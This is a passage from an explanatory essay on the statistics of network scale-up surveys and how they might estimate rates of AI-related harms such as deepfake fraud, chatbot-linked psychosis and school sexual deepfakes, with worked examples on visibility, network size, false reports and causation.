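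These surveys count victims who told somebody, but a scale-up estimate depends on how many people know about each victim. For visibility to be 30%, an average of 180 people would have to know. If only 40% of victims tell anyone, each of their stories would have to reach 450 people. If they tell five people each and those people don't pass it on, the average is two people per victim and visibility is 0.3%. Gossip might double visibility, but it would still be below 1%.

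A few very open victims could greatly raise the average number of acquaintances who know about the harm. Suppose that one victim in 20 posts a warning on social media and 300 acquaintances read it. The average would rise by 15, from 2 to 17. This would help a scale-up survey, but researchers could easily get the correction wrong if their second sample, of victims, was small. A sample of 30 victims has about a one-in-five chance of including nobody who posted. Researchers would then think that an average of two people knew about each victim, and their corrected estimate would be more than eight times too high.

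The game of contacts would also work poorly here. If visibility is 0.3%, a game as large as the one in Curitiba would find only about 14 acquaintances who knew about the harm, compared with the more than 3,000 who knew about the drug use there. Fraud victims who have told a few people could list them instead, but the list would miss anyone who heard from somebody else.

Houtti and colleagues cite studies in which only about half of known fraud victims admitted the fraud when surveyed. Victims who won't admit a fraud to a stranger have probably told fewer friends too. If they have told none, a second sample containing only the victims who admit it would overstate average visibility by a factor of two, and the corrected estimate would be half the true number.

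### When the victims don't know either

The victims discussed so far know what happened, whether or not they tell anyone, but victims of deepfake fraud may never learn that AI was involved. If a father believes that a faked kidnapping call about his daughter was real, he can tell all his friends about it and none of them will report a deepfake.

Suppose that deepfakes defraud 10,000 people and 4,000 of them realise how. A second sample of victims can include only those 4,000, so it measures how openly they talk about the fraud. Even a perfect correction would give an estimate of 4,000. No correction based on disclosure can recover the other 6,000, because they don't know that a deepfake was used and so can't tell anyone.

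In the YouGov poll, only 31% of Americans thought they could always or usually tell a real person's voice from an AI one. Among those aged 65 and over, 14% thought so, and 43% said they could rarely or never do it. The poll measured people's confidence, and some of the confident people are surely wrong. As in a direct survey, it would help to ask about impersonation first, because victims usually find out eventually that the caller was an impostor. Researchers would then need another source, such as recordings of the calls, to estimate what share of the impostors used AI.

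The people around someone with psychosis may recognize it when that person doesn't. A man who believes his chatbot has awoken doesn't think he is ill, so he won't volunteer for a study of people with delusions or tell researchers which friends know about his. His sister can still report him in a scale-up survey. The basic method can therefore count people whom the second sample misses, but researchers would have to ask relatives, instead of the patients, who else knows.

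### Telling a friend or filing a report

Advocates of scale-up surveys can point out that telling one friend is easier than filing a report and doesn't require knowing which agency handles deepfakes. Far more of the Australian fraud victims had told a friend about the fraud than had reported it.

A single report adds a case to the official count, but a friend who knows about the case adds almost nothing to a scale-up survey, because interviewers are very unlikely to call that friend. In a country of 20 million adults where 2,000 people a year fall for a deepfake, the authorities would receive 274 reports if 13.7% of victims reported it, as Australian fraud victims do. If two people knew about each victim, a scale-up survey with 2,000 respondents would pick up 0.4 reports on average. To get the true number, analysts would have to multiply the official count by about 7 and the basic scale-up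 estimate by 300. In practice the official count would be less complete than this, since many reports don't say whether AI was involved. Even so, a scale-up survey can compete with it only if dozens of people know what happened to the typical victim.

Shame reduces both kinds of report. Haghdoost and colleagues found that among 222 Iranian women recruited through health centres, visibility was 60% for abortions for medical reasons and 50% for miscarriages, but 8% for intentional abortions. The women's social circles may also have differed, but the reason for the abortion seems to have greatly affected how many people heard about it. Severity also affects what becomes known. In Uganda and Ethiopia, more people tended to know about an abortion if it had caused health complications. Scale-up surveys and incident databases would therefore both pick up a larger share of the worst AI harms than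 of the milder ones.

If deepfake fraud becomes less embarrassing, victims will tell more friends and file more reports. The survey estimate and the number of reports would then both rise even if the number of victims stayed the same, so a rise in both would be weak evidence that the harm was growing.

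## Do harmed people have ordinary social networks?

Even if acquaintances hear about every case, a scale-up estimate can be wrong because of who knows whom. Barrier effects occur when some respondents are more likely than others to know a victim. The degree ratio is the number of people an average victim knows, divided by the number an average person knows. Lubbers and colleagues rightly separate these two problems, which researchers sometimes lump together. A representative sample largely corrects for barrier effects but not for the degree ratio.

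American prisoners show how strong barrier effects can be. *How Many People Do You Know in Prison?* (Zheng, Salganik and Gelman, 2006) analysed interviews in which 1,370 Americans said how many men they knew in state or federal prison. The average was 1.0, but 70% knew none and almost 3% knew at least 10. If all respondents had been equally likely to know a prisoner, only about 37% would have known none. In a later survey that Lubbers and colleagues cite, Black men knew six times as many prisoners on average as White women. The overall average can still be right if the survey includes both groups in the right proportions.

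### One harm, four surveys

Suppose a harm affects 1,000 of a country's 10 million adults in a year, or 1 in 10,000. The average adult knows 600 people and hears about every victim among them. Researchers interview 2,000 adults. In the second and third rows of the table, half of each victim's acquaintances belong to a circle that makes up 1% of adults, such as a large online community.

| Victims' acquaintances | Sample | People each victim knows | Expected reports | 95% range of reports | Average estimate |
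|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Represents everyone | 600 | 120 | 99–141 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half in the circle | Represents everyone | 600 | 120 | 86–154 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half in the circle | Leaves out the circle | 600 | 61 | 45–76 | 1 in 19,800 |
| Spread evenly | Represents everyone | 300 | 60 | 45–75 | 1 in 20,000 |

When victims' acquaintances are concentrated in the circle, a representative sample should include about 20 of its members, who supply half of all the reports. One survey might happen to interview 12 of them and another 28, so the estimates vary more from survey to survey, but they are right on average. Interviewing more people reduces the variation.

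A sample that leaves out the circle still covers 99% of adults but loses half the reports. A sample with twice the correct share of circle members would give an estimate of about 1 in 6,700. Alexander risked this kind of overestimate by surveying blog readers who were unusually keen on AI. Similarly, Laga and colleagues mention in their review of the method a study that estimated an unusually high HIV rate for the United States after interviewing only Florida residents. Weighting can correct a sample with too few or too many members of the circle if researchers know who belongs to it and how large it is, but it can't correct a sample that contains none of them.

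In the last row the sample is perfect, but victims know half as many people as others do. They can generate only 300,000 potential reports instead of 600,000, so the estimate is half the true rate. If acquaintances hear of every case:

basic estimate = true rate × degree ratio

Interviewing everyone in the country would produce the same estimate of 1 in 20,000. Researchers also can't infer the cause from the number of reports, because a survey that leaves out the circle produces almost exactly as many.

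A ratio of 0.5 is lower than the available measurements for other groups. *Estimating and Correcting Degree Ratio Bias in the Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Kunke and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1995 study in which people with HIV and people on dialysis had networks about two-thirds as large as the average respondent's. The heavy drug users who played the game of contacts in Curitiba also seem to have known fewer people than average. Maltiel and colleagues put the combined effect of visibility and network size there at 54%. Since visibility alone was about 76%, the players' networks must have been roughly 70% of the usual size, which means small networks distorted the Curitiba estimate at least as much as secrecy did.

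Probe groups can have unusual networks too. If their members know 750 people each in a country where the average is 600, respondents will appear to know 25% more people than they do. A harm whose victims know 300 people would then come out at 40% of its true rate instead of 50%. This is a reason to be careful about using occupations as probe groups, since priests, for example, know far more people than most of us do.

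### Measuring how unevenly people mix

Zheng and colleagues measured barrier effects by looking at how much the answers varied, where earlier researchers had mostly used the averages. Their model multiplies three quantities to get the number of group members a respondent should know:

expected reports = network size × group's share of all ties × respondent's relative chance of knowing a member

The relative chance averages 1 across the population. If it is exactly 1 for everyone, answers from people with equally large networks will vary only by luck. If it is much higher for some people, there will be more zeros and more large numbers. In the model, overdispersion measures this extra variation as the variance of the answers divided by their mean, after allowing for network size. A value of 1 means random mixing.

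First names had overdispersion values between 1 and 2, and twins were close to 1, as expected for a trait that occurs in families at random. People with diabetes and women who had recently given birth were between 2 and 3. Homeless people had the highest value, about 10, because they are concentrated in certain places and social circles.

The required sample size rises in proportion to the overdispersion. In the table, concentrating half of victims' acquaintances in 1% of the population produces an overdispersion of about 2.5, so researchers would need about 2.5 times as many interviews for the same precision. They could also detect this concentration from the answers, because about 17 of the 2,000 respondents should know two or more victims, compared with only three or four under even mixing.

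A yes-or-no question would hide this pattern and bias the estimate, because someone in the circle who knows three victims can say yes only once. About 78 people would say yes, which the formula for yes-or-no answers would turn into a rate of 1 in 15,100. So for a rare harm, the shortcut of asking just whether respondents know a victim is safe only if the victims are not bunched together. Asking those who say yes how many victims they know avoids the problem and adds little to the survey.

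The model estimates a group's share of all ties rather than its share of the population, so it does not correct for the degree ratio. Respondents in the American data knew 0.63 homeless people on average. With an average network of 750 and a population of 280 million, that gives about 240,000 homeless people, but only if homeless people know as many others as everyone else does. If they know half as many, the estimate rises to about 470,000.

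Maltiel and colleagues built uneven mixing into a model that estimates the size of the group directly. Each respondent's chance of knowing a member varies around an average, and the model uses the spread of the answers to calculate the uncertainty of the estimate. They tested it on 100 simulated surveys of 500 people each. Including uneven mixing reduced the average error only from 14.5% to 12.8%, but it improved the margins of error much more. The 95% intervals contained the true size in 94% of surveys, compared with 48% when the model left out uneven mixing.

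This is what we'd expect from the table, since uneven mixing in a good sample mostly makes researchers overconfident. When the team also hid some group members from their acquaintances, allowing for uneven mixing alone barely helped, and the average error was 45%. Adding accurate outside information on visibility reduced it to 7%. On real American data for 29 groups of known size, modelling uneven mixing reduced the average error from 149% of the true size to 93%.

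Lubbers and colleagues describe a newer model by Baum that lets both network size and mixing depend on characteristics such as gender and ethnicity. But no model can recover the reports of people the survey never reached.

### Correcting for small networks

Interviewing a second sample, of harmed people, corrects for the degree ratio and visibility together. Laga, Kunke and colleagues looked for a cheaper correction that uses only the original survey. Their idea is that respondents' own networks hold a clue to victims' networks. If the people who report victims mostly have small networks themselves, victims probably do too. The method has three steps:

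1. For every group, including the hidden one, measure how steeply the number of reports rises with the respondent's network size.
2. For the groups of known size, check how this slope relates to the error in the basic estimate.
3. Use that relationship to predict the hidden group's degree ratio, and divide the basic estimate by it.

The correction removed 97% and 84% of the average error in two simulations, but less in real surveys. Across all the groups of known size, it reduced the average error by 36% in an American survey and by 47% in a Rwandan one. The Rwandan improvement fell to 15% without priests, whose networks are exceptionally large. It is unclear how well the correction worked in the American survey for groups other than first names, because the paper's text reports a 36% improvement but its table shows a slight worsening.

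There are two further reasons for caution with AI harms. A survey that produces only a few dozen reports can't measure the slope precisely, and hidden cases can distort it. Laga, Kunke and colleagues suspect that twins and people with diabetes distorted some of their American results, because people often don't know which of their acquaintances belong to either group. Someone with 2,000 acquaintances probably knows less about each of them than someone with 200 does, and so may miss a larger share of the victims among them. Victims who keep the harm secret would then appear to have small networks even if their networks were of ordinary size.

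In *Comparing the Robustness of Simple Network Scale-Up Method (NSUM) Estimators*, Kunke, Laga and colleagues (2024) tested whether the standard pooled estimator or a simple average of respondents' own proportions is more robust when people mix unevenly. The simple average gives more weight to people with small networks.

They used the complete Facebook networks of 100 American colleges from 2005, where the true size of every group was known. They picked 999 tightly knit groups, such as the residents of a dormitory or the students in one year, and simulated 500 surveys of 500 people for each. Averaging had a smaller typical error than pooling for 61.5% of the groups, and for 80% of the 290 groups with a degree ratio below 0.8. Pooling tended to have the smaller error when the ratio was close to 1.

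This looks like good news for counting isolated people, but the groups made up 2.2% of their networks on average, and the advantage nearly disappears for rare harms. Suppose people are twice as likely to know someone inside their own group as someone outside it. The formulas that Kunke and colleagues derive then give these average estimates:

| True rate | Pooling | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5.8% | 6.5% |
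| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Averaging helps with the common harm because the sample includes many victims, who have small networks and know other victims. For the rare harm, a survey of 2,000 people includes almost no victims whose answers could receive the extra weight. The formulas don't account for the possibility that victims' friends also have small networks, in which case averaging might still help a little.

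Averaging respondents' proportions also makes the estimate more sensitive to single answers. A respondent with an estimated 20 acquaintances who reports one victim contributes a proportion of 5%. In a survey of 2,000 people, that answer alone would produce an estimate of 1 in 40,000. Kunke and colleagues suggest calculating both versions, which is sensible because it requires no extra data. A large gap would show that people with small networks are reporting a disproportionate share of the cases.

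### Heavy chatbot users

People who have a crisis involving a chatbot may be lonely and know few others. Some evidence suggests that heavy users see less of other people, but the studies measure time and contact, not the number of acquaintances, which a scale-up survey requires.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the best experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than 30 assistants. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical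 tasks, so they may not resemble people at risk of a crisis.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a more relevant group, users of the companion service Character.AI. They surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people, but the link was weak. Use that was one standard deviation higher went with about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people.

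Other evidence suggests that chatbots may not cause people's isolation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), many users say they turned to AI because they already lacked social connections.

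A single estimate will be too low whether chatbots make people isolated or isolated people choose chatbots, because the degree ratio is below 1 in both cases. But if chatbots gradually reduce the number of people their users know, the ratio will also fall from year to year, and a scale-up survey could miss a real increase in crises.

The size of the effect depends on how the survey defines knowing someone. The usual American definition allows up to two years since the last contact, so a man who has spent the past three months talking mostly to a chatbot still counts as knowing his colleagues and cousins. Lubbers and colleagues also mention a study that followed people over time and found that disruptive life events had little effect on how many people they knew. A stricter definition, such as having shared a meal in the past year, would probably make the same man's network look much smaller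 than average. But it would also limit reports about him to people who are more likely to have noticed that something was wrong, so it isn't obvious which definition would give the better estimate.

If people in a chatbot-linked crisis had networks two-thirds of the average size, like the patients with HIV, researchers would have to multiply their estimate by 1.5, raising an estimate of 5,000 crises to 7,500. That error is serious but much smaller than the factor of 20 needed if only 5% of acquaintances know about both the crisis and the chatbot. Isolation probably also makes crises less visible, because a friend who hasn't called for months won't notice a delusion.

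### Fraud victims and age

Age affects fraud surveys through both mixing and network size. Zheng and colleagues found that Americans over 65 had networks 14% smaller than those of younger adults with similar incomes, education and other characteristics. People with low incomes also knew fewer people, while those with a college education or a job outside the home knew more. If all of a scam's victims were over 65 and otherwise typical, the degree ratio would be a little under 0.9, and the estimate would be slightly more than 10% too low. The full age gap in network size is probably wider, because most people over 65 have retired and the 14% figure is adjusted for employment.

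These interviews, from 1998 and 1999, cover older people in general, and fraud victims may differ from them. People who live alone may be easier to defraud because they have nobody to ask whether a call sounds suspicious, which would lower the degree ratio. But a scam that clones a grandson's voice needs a victim with a grandson, so its victims have at least some family. Without a survey of victims, we can only guess whether they know more or fewer people than others their age.

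Uneven mixing is a bigger problem if the survey reaches few older people. An online panel may have few members in their eighties and none in care homes. Researchers can reduce the problem by setting quotas for older age groups and interviewing some people by telephone. The probe names should also include enough names common among older people, or older people's reports will imply too high a rate.

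### When the whole school knows

Sexual deepfakes in schools pose almost the reverse difficulty. These are AI-made sexual images of real people, often pupils, and one image can spread through a school in a day. Hundreds of pupils may know about a single victim, including many who have never spoken to her.

High visibility helps a scale-up survey, but it makes a simple yes-or-no question easy to misread. Suppose that deepfakes target 1 pupil in 10,000 each year, that cases are scattered at random, and that everyone in a school hears about each one. If every school has 1,000 pupils, about 9.5% of pupils will say they know of a targeted schoolmate. Treating this as the share of pupils affected would overstate the rate by a factor of 950. The New Zealand survey in which one in nine young people reported exposure to deepfakes needs similar care, because exposure includes anyone who encountered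 a deepfake, and a single image can reach hundreds of people.

School size also changes the answers. At the same true rate, 4.9% of pupils would say yes in schools of 500 and 13.9% in schools of 1,500, so pupils at large schools would wrongly appear to be in greater danger.

Researchers could calculate the rate if they knew how many victims each school had, but they can't get that number from a yes answer. One boy with an app may target 20 classmates. Suppose 4.9% of pupils in schools of 1,000 say yes. The rate is about 1 in 20,000 if each incident has one victim, and 1 in 1,000 if each has 20. Asking pupils how many schoolmates had been targeted would narrow this range, though pupils may know about an incident without knowing about every victim.

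A proper scale-up question would ask how many pupils at the respondent's own school had been targeted in the past year. Researchers could divide the answer by the school's recorded enrolment and would need no probe groups. Small friendship circles would matter much less, because even a pupil with no friends has as many schoolmates as everyone else at the school.

The choice of schools would then matter more than the number of pupils. A survey of 1,000 pupils in 20 schools of 1,000 covers only 20,000 potential victims, however many classmates report the same case. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an average of two of those 20,000 would be victims, and there is about a 14% chance that none would be. If the 1,000 respondents came from 1,000 schools of that size, they would cover a million pupils and about 100 victims.

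## Are the reported cases real, and did AI cause them?

Although hidden cases make a scale-up estimate too low, even a few false reports can make it much too high if the harm is rare. Suppose a harm affects 1 person in 10,000, and respondents know of every case but also wrongly attribute the harm to 1 in 5,000 of their acquaintances. If 2,000 respondents each know 600 people, they will report about 120 real cases and 240 false ones. The estimate will be three times too high, even though only about one respondent in nine is wrong about anyone.

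The precision of reports, meaning the share that are correct, is a third in this example. Precision falls as the harm gets rarer, because there are fewer real cases to report but just as many acquaintances to misjudge:

| True rate | Basic estimate if friends know of every case | Precision | Precision if friends know of 1 case in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 98 | 98% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 830 | 83% | 33% |
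| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 33% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 5% | 0.5% |

The true rates in the last two rows differ by a factor of ten, but the estimates are close enough that a survey could easily fail to distinguish them.

Correcting for hidden cases increases the error from false reports, because the correction multiplies them along with the true ones. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, friends know of 1 case in 10, and false reports bring the uncorrected estimate to 1 in 4,800, about twice the true rate. Multiplying by 10 gives 1 in 480, which is 21 times the true rate. Correcting for visibility without measuring precision can therefore produce a less accurate estimate than making no correction.

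### Why most studies assume perfect precision

Feehan and Salganik drew attention to false reports, but in their main analysis they followed earlier studies and assumed there were none. Researchers who count drug injectors worry mostly that injectors hide their drug use, and few respondents have a reason to make one up.

The assumption also makes the generalised method workable, because researchers can't sample people whom others wrongly believe to inject drugs. Feehan and Salganik repeatedly tried and failed to find a practical way to count the reports that both members and non-members receive.

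Feehan and Salganik considered two ways of measuring precision directly. One is to interview each person whom a respondent reports, which has proved impractical. The other is to question a whole network of people about themselves and each other, as an earlier study of political attitudes did with thousands of Facebook users. Feehan and Salganik doubted that such a study could include enough members of a stigmatised group. If a harm affects 1 person in 10,000, a network of 10,000 people would contain about one victim.

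They advise showing how the estimate changes with precision, the share of reports that are correct. An estimate of 1 in 3,300 would become 1 in 3,700 if 90% of reports were correct and 1 in 33,000 if 10% were. Reporting this range is honest, but the range is too wide to be much use unless researchers can rule out part of it.

### Honest mistakes about AI harms

"AI psychosis" is less clearly defined than "injects drugs." Among the 66 descriptions that Alexander could classify in his blog survey, precision is 91% if we count anything that seemed psychotic or eccentric to him and 9% if we count only new psychosis in people with no known risk factor.

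Professionals can blur the definition too. The Society of Digital Psychiatry asked 95 respondents whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms were influenced by a chatbot. Its write-up describes the 31 who said yes as having encountered, directly or through a close colleague, a person "using AI for mental-health purposes". That description is much broader than the question, since most people who ask a chatbot about anxiety don't develop new symptoms.

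News coverage can also produce false reports. A respondent who has just read about chatbot delusions may reinterpret a cousin's odd behaviour, or count somebody they know only from a story on social media. As concern about AI grows, a larger share of reports may be false. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* found that the share of Americans who were very concerned about AI worsening mental health rose from 35% in June 2025 to 43% in spring 2026, and from 29% to 45% among adults under 30.

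Respondents also misremember dates. If the question covers the past 12 months but people include cases from the past 18, a harm that occurs at a steady rate will look 50% more common than it is. A harm that doubles every year will look about 29% more common, because a smaller share of its cases are old enough to be included by mistake.

Recall error affects the probe groups as well. Laga and colleagues report that people count members of small groups one by one but judge large groups by "feel" and often answer in multiples of five. If respondents forget a fifth of the people they know in the probe groups, the estimated rate of the harm will be 25% too high. Recall may also get worse as a survey goes on, so respondents asked about AI harms at the end could forget cases they would have remembered at the beginning.

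Mistakes about cause are the hardest to detect. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten about a relative with an alternative theory of evolution, which the relative calls "noctogenesis". After years of apparent inactivity, the relative resumed work on it, seemingly with a chatbot's help. Alexander says that if he had known the man less well, he would have thought the chatbot had caused the theory. Most of a person's 600 acquaintances know them less well than Alexander knew his relative. Friends of fraud victims can likewise blame a deepfake for an ordinary scam.

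### Careless and malicious answers

Some respondents type nonsense, and a single absurd number can outweigh hundreds of sensible answers. *Robust Network Scale-up Method Estimators* compares eight techniques for reducing the influence of extreme answers with the usual pooled and averaged estimators. The eight include using the median answer and using a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest tenth of the answers before averaging.

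The tests used simulated networks of a million people and surveys of 500. In the contaminated surveys, up to 10% of the answers were wrong. Half of the wrong answers were zero, and the other half put all the respondent's acquaintances in the group. For a group making up 1% of the population, the best technique cut the error of the averaged estimator by at least a factor of ten. When no answers were contaminated, the usual estimators did best.

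The same study also used a real online survey from January 2023, in which people in the United Kingdom answered questions about their 15 closest contacts. Official statistics put the share of the population in hospital with COVID-19 during the previous month at 0.044% and the share who died at 0.005%. The table compares these figures with three of the estimates:

| Event | Official figure | Usual estimators | Trimmed mean | Median |
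|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill in the past month | 9.7% | 17.4% | 11.9% | 13.3% |
| In hospital in the past month | 0.044% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Died in the past month | 0.005% | 5.8% | 0.75% | 0% |
| Vaccinated | 88.2% | 62.4% | 65.3% | 73.3% |

The usual estimate for illness was less than twice the official figure, but the estimate for deaths was more than 1,000 times too high. An error that large would arise if just 1 respondent in 17 claimed that all 15 of their contacts had died. Some answers were close to 15, which suggests malice, although the survey may also have attracted people whom the illness had affected badly.

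One of the other techniques estimated hospital cases at 0.054%, very close to the official figure. But it estimated that only 0.08% of people were ill on the day of the survey, when the official figure was 1.5%. Without the official statistics, nobody could have known which estimate to trust.

These techniques would often discard the real cases of rare AI harms. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people, only about 6% of respondents will know a victim. A trimmed mean that drops the highest tenth of the answers will drop all of theirs and give an estimate of zero, and the median will also be zero. The simulations didn't test any group smaller than 1% of the population, which is 100 times the rate of this harm.

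Extreme answers can also be true when people mix unevenly. In data from Spain's 2023 general election, where people often know mostly supporters of their own party, simple averaging put the far-right party Vox at 15.4% of the vote and the median version put it at 8.3%. Vox actually won 13.9%.

Researchers can easily spot a respondent who claims to know 600 victims of deepfake fraud. They can question that person again or check how much the estimate changes without the answer. A false answer of "one" is a much bigger problem because it looks the same as a true answer.

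### A survey in which one in seven said yes

The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public opinion on AI from around the world, has published a far higher figure than Alexander's. Its *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* combines two samples. In one, 1,033 people answered open-ended questions about public opinion and safeguards on Remesh, a platform for large online discussions. In the other, 1,055 people completed psychological questionnaires, including a 21-item inventory of delusional thinking. The project calls the combined sample "semi-representative". According to its *Global Dialogues*, participants in its regular surveys come from Prolific, where people take online studies for money.

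In the survey, 13.7% of respondents reported seeing reality-distorting effects from AI in a close friend or partner. When relatives, co-workers, casual acquaintances and online contacts were also counted, nearly 60% knew someone who had shared or shown signs of "a deeply concerning experience" related to chatbot use.

The Collective Intelligence Project's articles paraphrase the question instead of quoting it, and the paraphrases differ. *How the World Lives with AI* uses "a friend", while the original article uses "a close friend or partner". Neither article mentions a time limit or defines a distortion of reality. Respondents could have said yes because of a partner hospitalised with delusions or a friend who kept quoting false facts from ChatGPT.

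Neither article gives the number of close friends and partners either. If it is ten per respondent, the formula for yes-or-no answers gives:

rate = −ln(1 − 0.137) ÷ 10 ≈ 1.5%, or 1 in 68

This is about 120 times Alexander's unrounded rate of 1 in 8,100. Only 1.7% of his respondents said yes, even though each was reporting on about 15 times as many people. The assumption of ten close ties can't explain the whole gap, because even if the project's respondents had been thinking of 150 people each, the rate would be about 1 in 1,000, still eight times Alexander's.

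Some respondents may have said yes carelessly. These mistakes raise the estimated rate more when each respondent is asked about fewer people. If 1 respondent in 200 wrongly says yes, that adds 1 in 2,000 to the rate when the question covers ten close ties, but only 1 in 30,000 when it covers 150 people. But mistakes would account for most of the project's result only if more than 1 respondent in 15 wrongly said yes, which seems like too many. The passage of time doesn't explain much either, since the surveys took place within months of each other.

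The definition probably explains most of the difference. In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, 36.3% of people had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. At that rate, a person with ten close friends would have three or four who had felt this, and might well describe one of them as having a distorted sense of reality. If Alexander's rate is right for psychosis, only about one of the roughly 140 people who said yes was describing a psychotic episode. The others could still have been describing real harms, but the percentage alone doesn't show what they were describing.

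The project's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If 60% of respondents know an affected person among 600 acquaintances, the rate is about 1 in 650. That is roughly a tenth of the 1 in 68 estimated among close friends, even though "deeply concerning" sounds at least as broad as "reality-distorting". At 1 in 68, the average respondent would have about nine affected acquaintances, and nearly everyone would have said yes if they knew about them. People may know less about casual acquaintances than about close friends, but false reports could produce the same pattern if some respondents tend to say yes regardless of how many people the question covers.

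In YouGov's American poll, 6% of people had used AI for therapy, whereas 67% of those in the Collective Intelligence Project's international surveys used it for emotional support at least once a month. This gap suggests that the wording and the sample both affect the results. Emotional support is broader than therapy, and people who take online studies probably use chatbots more than most.

In the sample of 1,055 people, respondents with higher scores for delusional thinking were more likely to hide the extent of their AI use from family and therapists. The correlation was 0.42, so the scores account for about 18% of the variation in hiding. Most people with high scores aren't ill, but if the same pattern holds among people in crisis, the most serious cases will be among the hardest for friends to recognise. The project's survey could therefore have missed severe cases while collecting many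 mild ones.

### Checking the reports

A question about a concrete event leaves less room for interpretation. Researchers could ask about acquaintances who received emergency psychiatric care in the past 12 months after talking to a chatbot for several hours a day. A respondent who only thinks a friend relies too much on ChatGPT would have to answer no. Similarly, a question about fraud could ask about impersonation instead of deepfakes. However, fewer friends will know these details, so cases will be less visible to respondents. The count would also exclude psychosis that never led to emergency care, so researchers would have to describe the result as a rate of severe cases.

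Researchers could also ask respondents to describe each case and have clinicians judge the descriptions. Respondents should usually be able to identify the people they counted, because people count the members of small groups one by one. If clinicians accept 40 of 120 descriptions, the estimated precision is 33%, with a sampling range of about 25% to 42%, which is much narrower than the range researchers would get by guessing. Two clinicians should judge each description separately, since Alexander's results show how much the estimate depends on what counts as a case.

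A clinician who reads a respondent's description can't examine the person described. If the respondent sincerely believes that a friend was healthy before using a chatbot, the clinician will probably believe it too. Asking how the respondent knows would help, because someone who visited the friend in hospital is a better source than someone who heard the story at a party. Even then, coding from descriptions measures how many reports are credible, and some credible reports will be wrong.

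Asking follow-up questions about individual cases also conflicts with a technique that makes people more willing to answer. Laga and colleagues describe surveys in which each respondent is randomly given either a sensitive question or a harmless one, and the researchers never learn which. People answer more truthfully, but researchers get only an average and can't ask about individual cases. For AI harms, the follow-up questions are probably more useful than the extra privacy.

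Decoy items can reveal respondents who say yes to anything. Researchers could invent a chatbot and ask respondents how many people they know who had a crisis after using it. If 10 of 2,000 respondents report a case, researchers can estimate that about 10 reports about real chatbots were also made up. If there were 130 reports about real chatbots, subtracting 10 would leave 120. But people who would never report a crisis involving an unknown product may still wrongly blame ChatGPT for a friend's mania, so the decoy gives only a minimum for false reports.

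A rare group of known size is a better check for false reports than a common one. Alexander's questions about twins and people named Michael couldn't have detected a false-report rate of 1 in 5,000, which would add only 0.02 percentage points to the 1.3% of Americans named Michael. In the British survey, COVID-19 deaths were so rare that the false answers were obvious.

### Involved in the harm or the cause of it

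Even a survey with no false reports wouldn't show how many people AI had harmed. An AI-involved event is one in which the person used a chatbot, or the fraudster used a deepfake, as part of what happened. An AI-caused event is one that would not have happened otherwise, or not at that time or with that severity. The two rates are related:

AI-caused rate = AI-involved rate × share of those events that AI caused

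Coincidence alone can produce many AI-involved events. Suppose 30 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, and 40% of them use chatbots regularly. Even if chatbots were harmless, 12 in 100,000 people would be regular users who had a first episode that year. That is about 1 in 8,300, almost the same as Alexander's loose rate. His respondents had to see signs of AI psychosis, so they wouldn't have reported every such coincidence, but coincidence could still account for all the cases they did report.

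Researchers quoted in Columbia Magazine say they have no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and suspect that the people in reported cases were already close to serious mental illness. Girgis, one of the researchers, compares chatbots to other online content that affirms patients' delusions, and suspects that a chatbot's personalised feedback strengthens the effect. If that is right, a person's vulnerability and the chatbot can both be causes.

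If a chatbot triggers an episode that would otherwise have happened two years later, it has caused a case this year but not an additional case over the person's lifetime. The chatbot may still have done serious harm, for instance if the person was about to finish university.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares certain cases to *folie à deux*, in which a person adopts the delusions of someone they live with and usually recovers after the two are separated. If a delusion likewise fades after someone stops using a chatbot, that is some evidence that the chatbot helped cause it. But families often take away the phone in the same week that a doctor prescribes medication, and either could explain the recovery.

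For fraud, the relevant comparison is between a scam with a deepfake and the same scam without one. If 2% of people pay when they hear a cloned voice and 1% pay when they hear an ordinary impostor, AI caused half the losses from the cloned-voice calls. This calculation leaves out any extra calls scammers make because AI makes calling cheaper. If AI lets them call twice as many people, it caused all the losses from the additional calls, including those an ordinary impostor could have caused.

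The methods differ in how much they can contribute to each rate:

| Method | Rate of AI-involved events | Rate of AI-caused events |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up survey | Yes, as acquaintances understand them | No |
| Incident reports | No | No, though a detailed report may show how AI contributed to one case |
| Direct survey | Yes, as victims understand them | No |
| Company logs | Yes, for signs in conversations | Only for differences between versions of a chatbot, if the company assigns them at random |
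| Health records | Yes, for patients, if staff ask about AI | A rough upper limit, from changes in the total number of cases |

An experiment would measure causation most directly, but it would have to be very large to detect a rare harm. To have a good chance of detecting that chatbots double a yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for a year. The experiment in which 625 Americans gave up AI assistants could measure loneliness, but it was too small to measure psychosis. A large AI company has enough users to compare two versions of its chatbot on this scale. It would still need medical data to know who became ill, and the comparison wouldn't show what would have happened without a chatbot.

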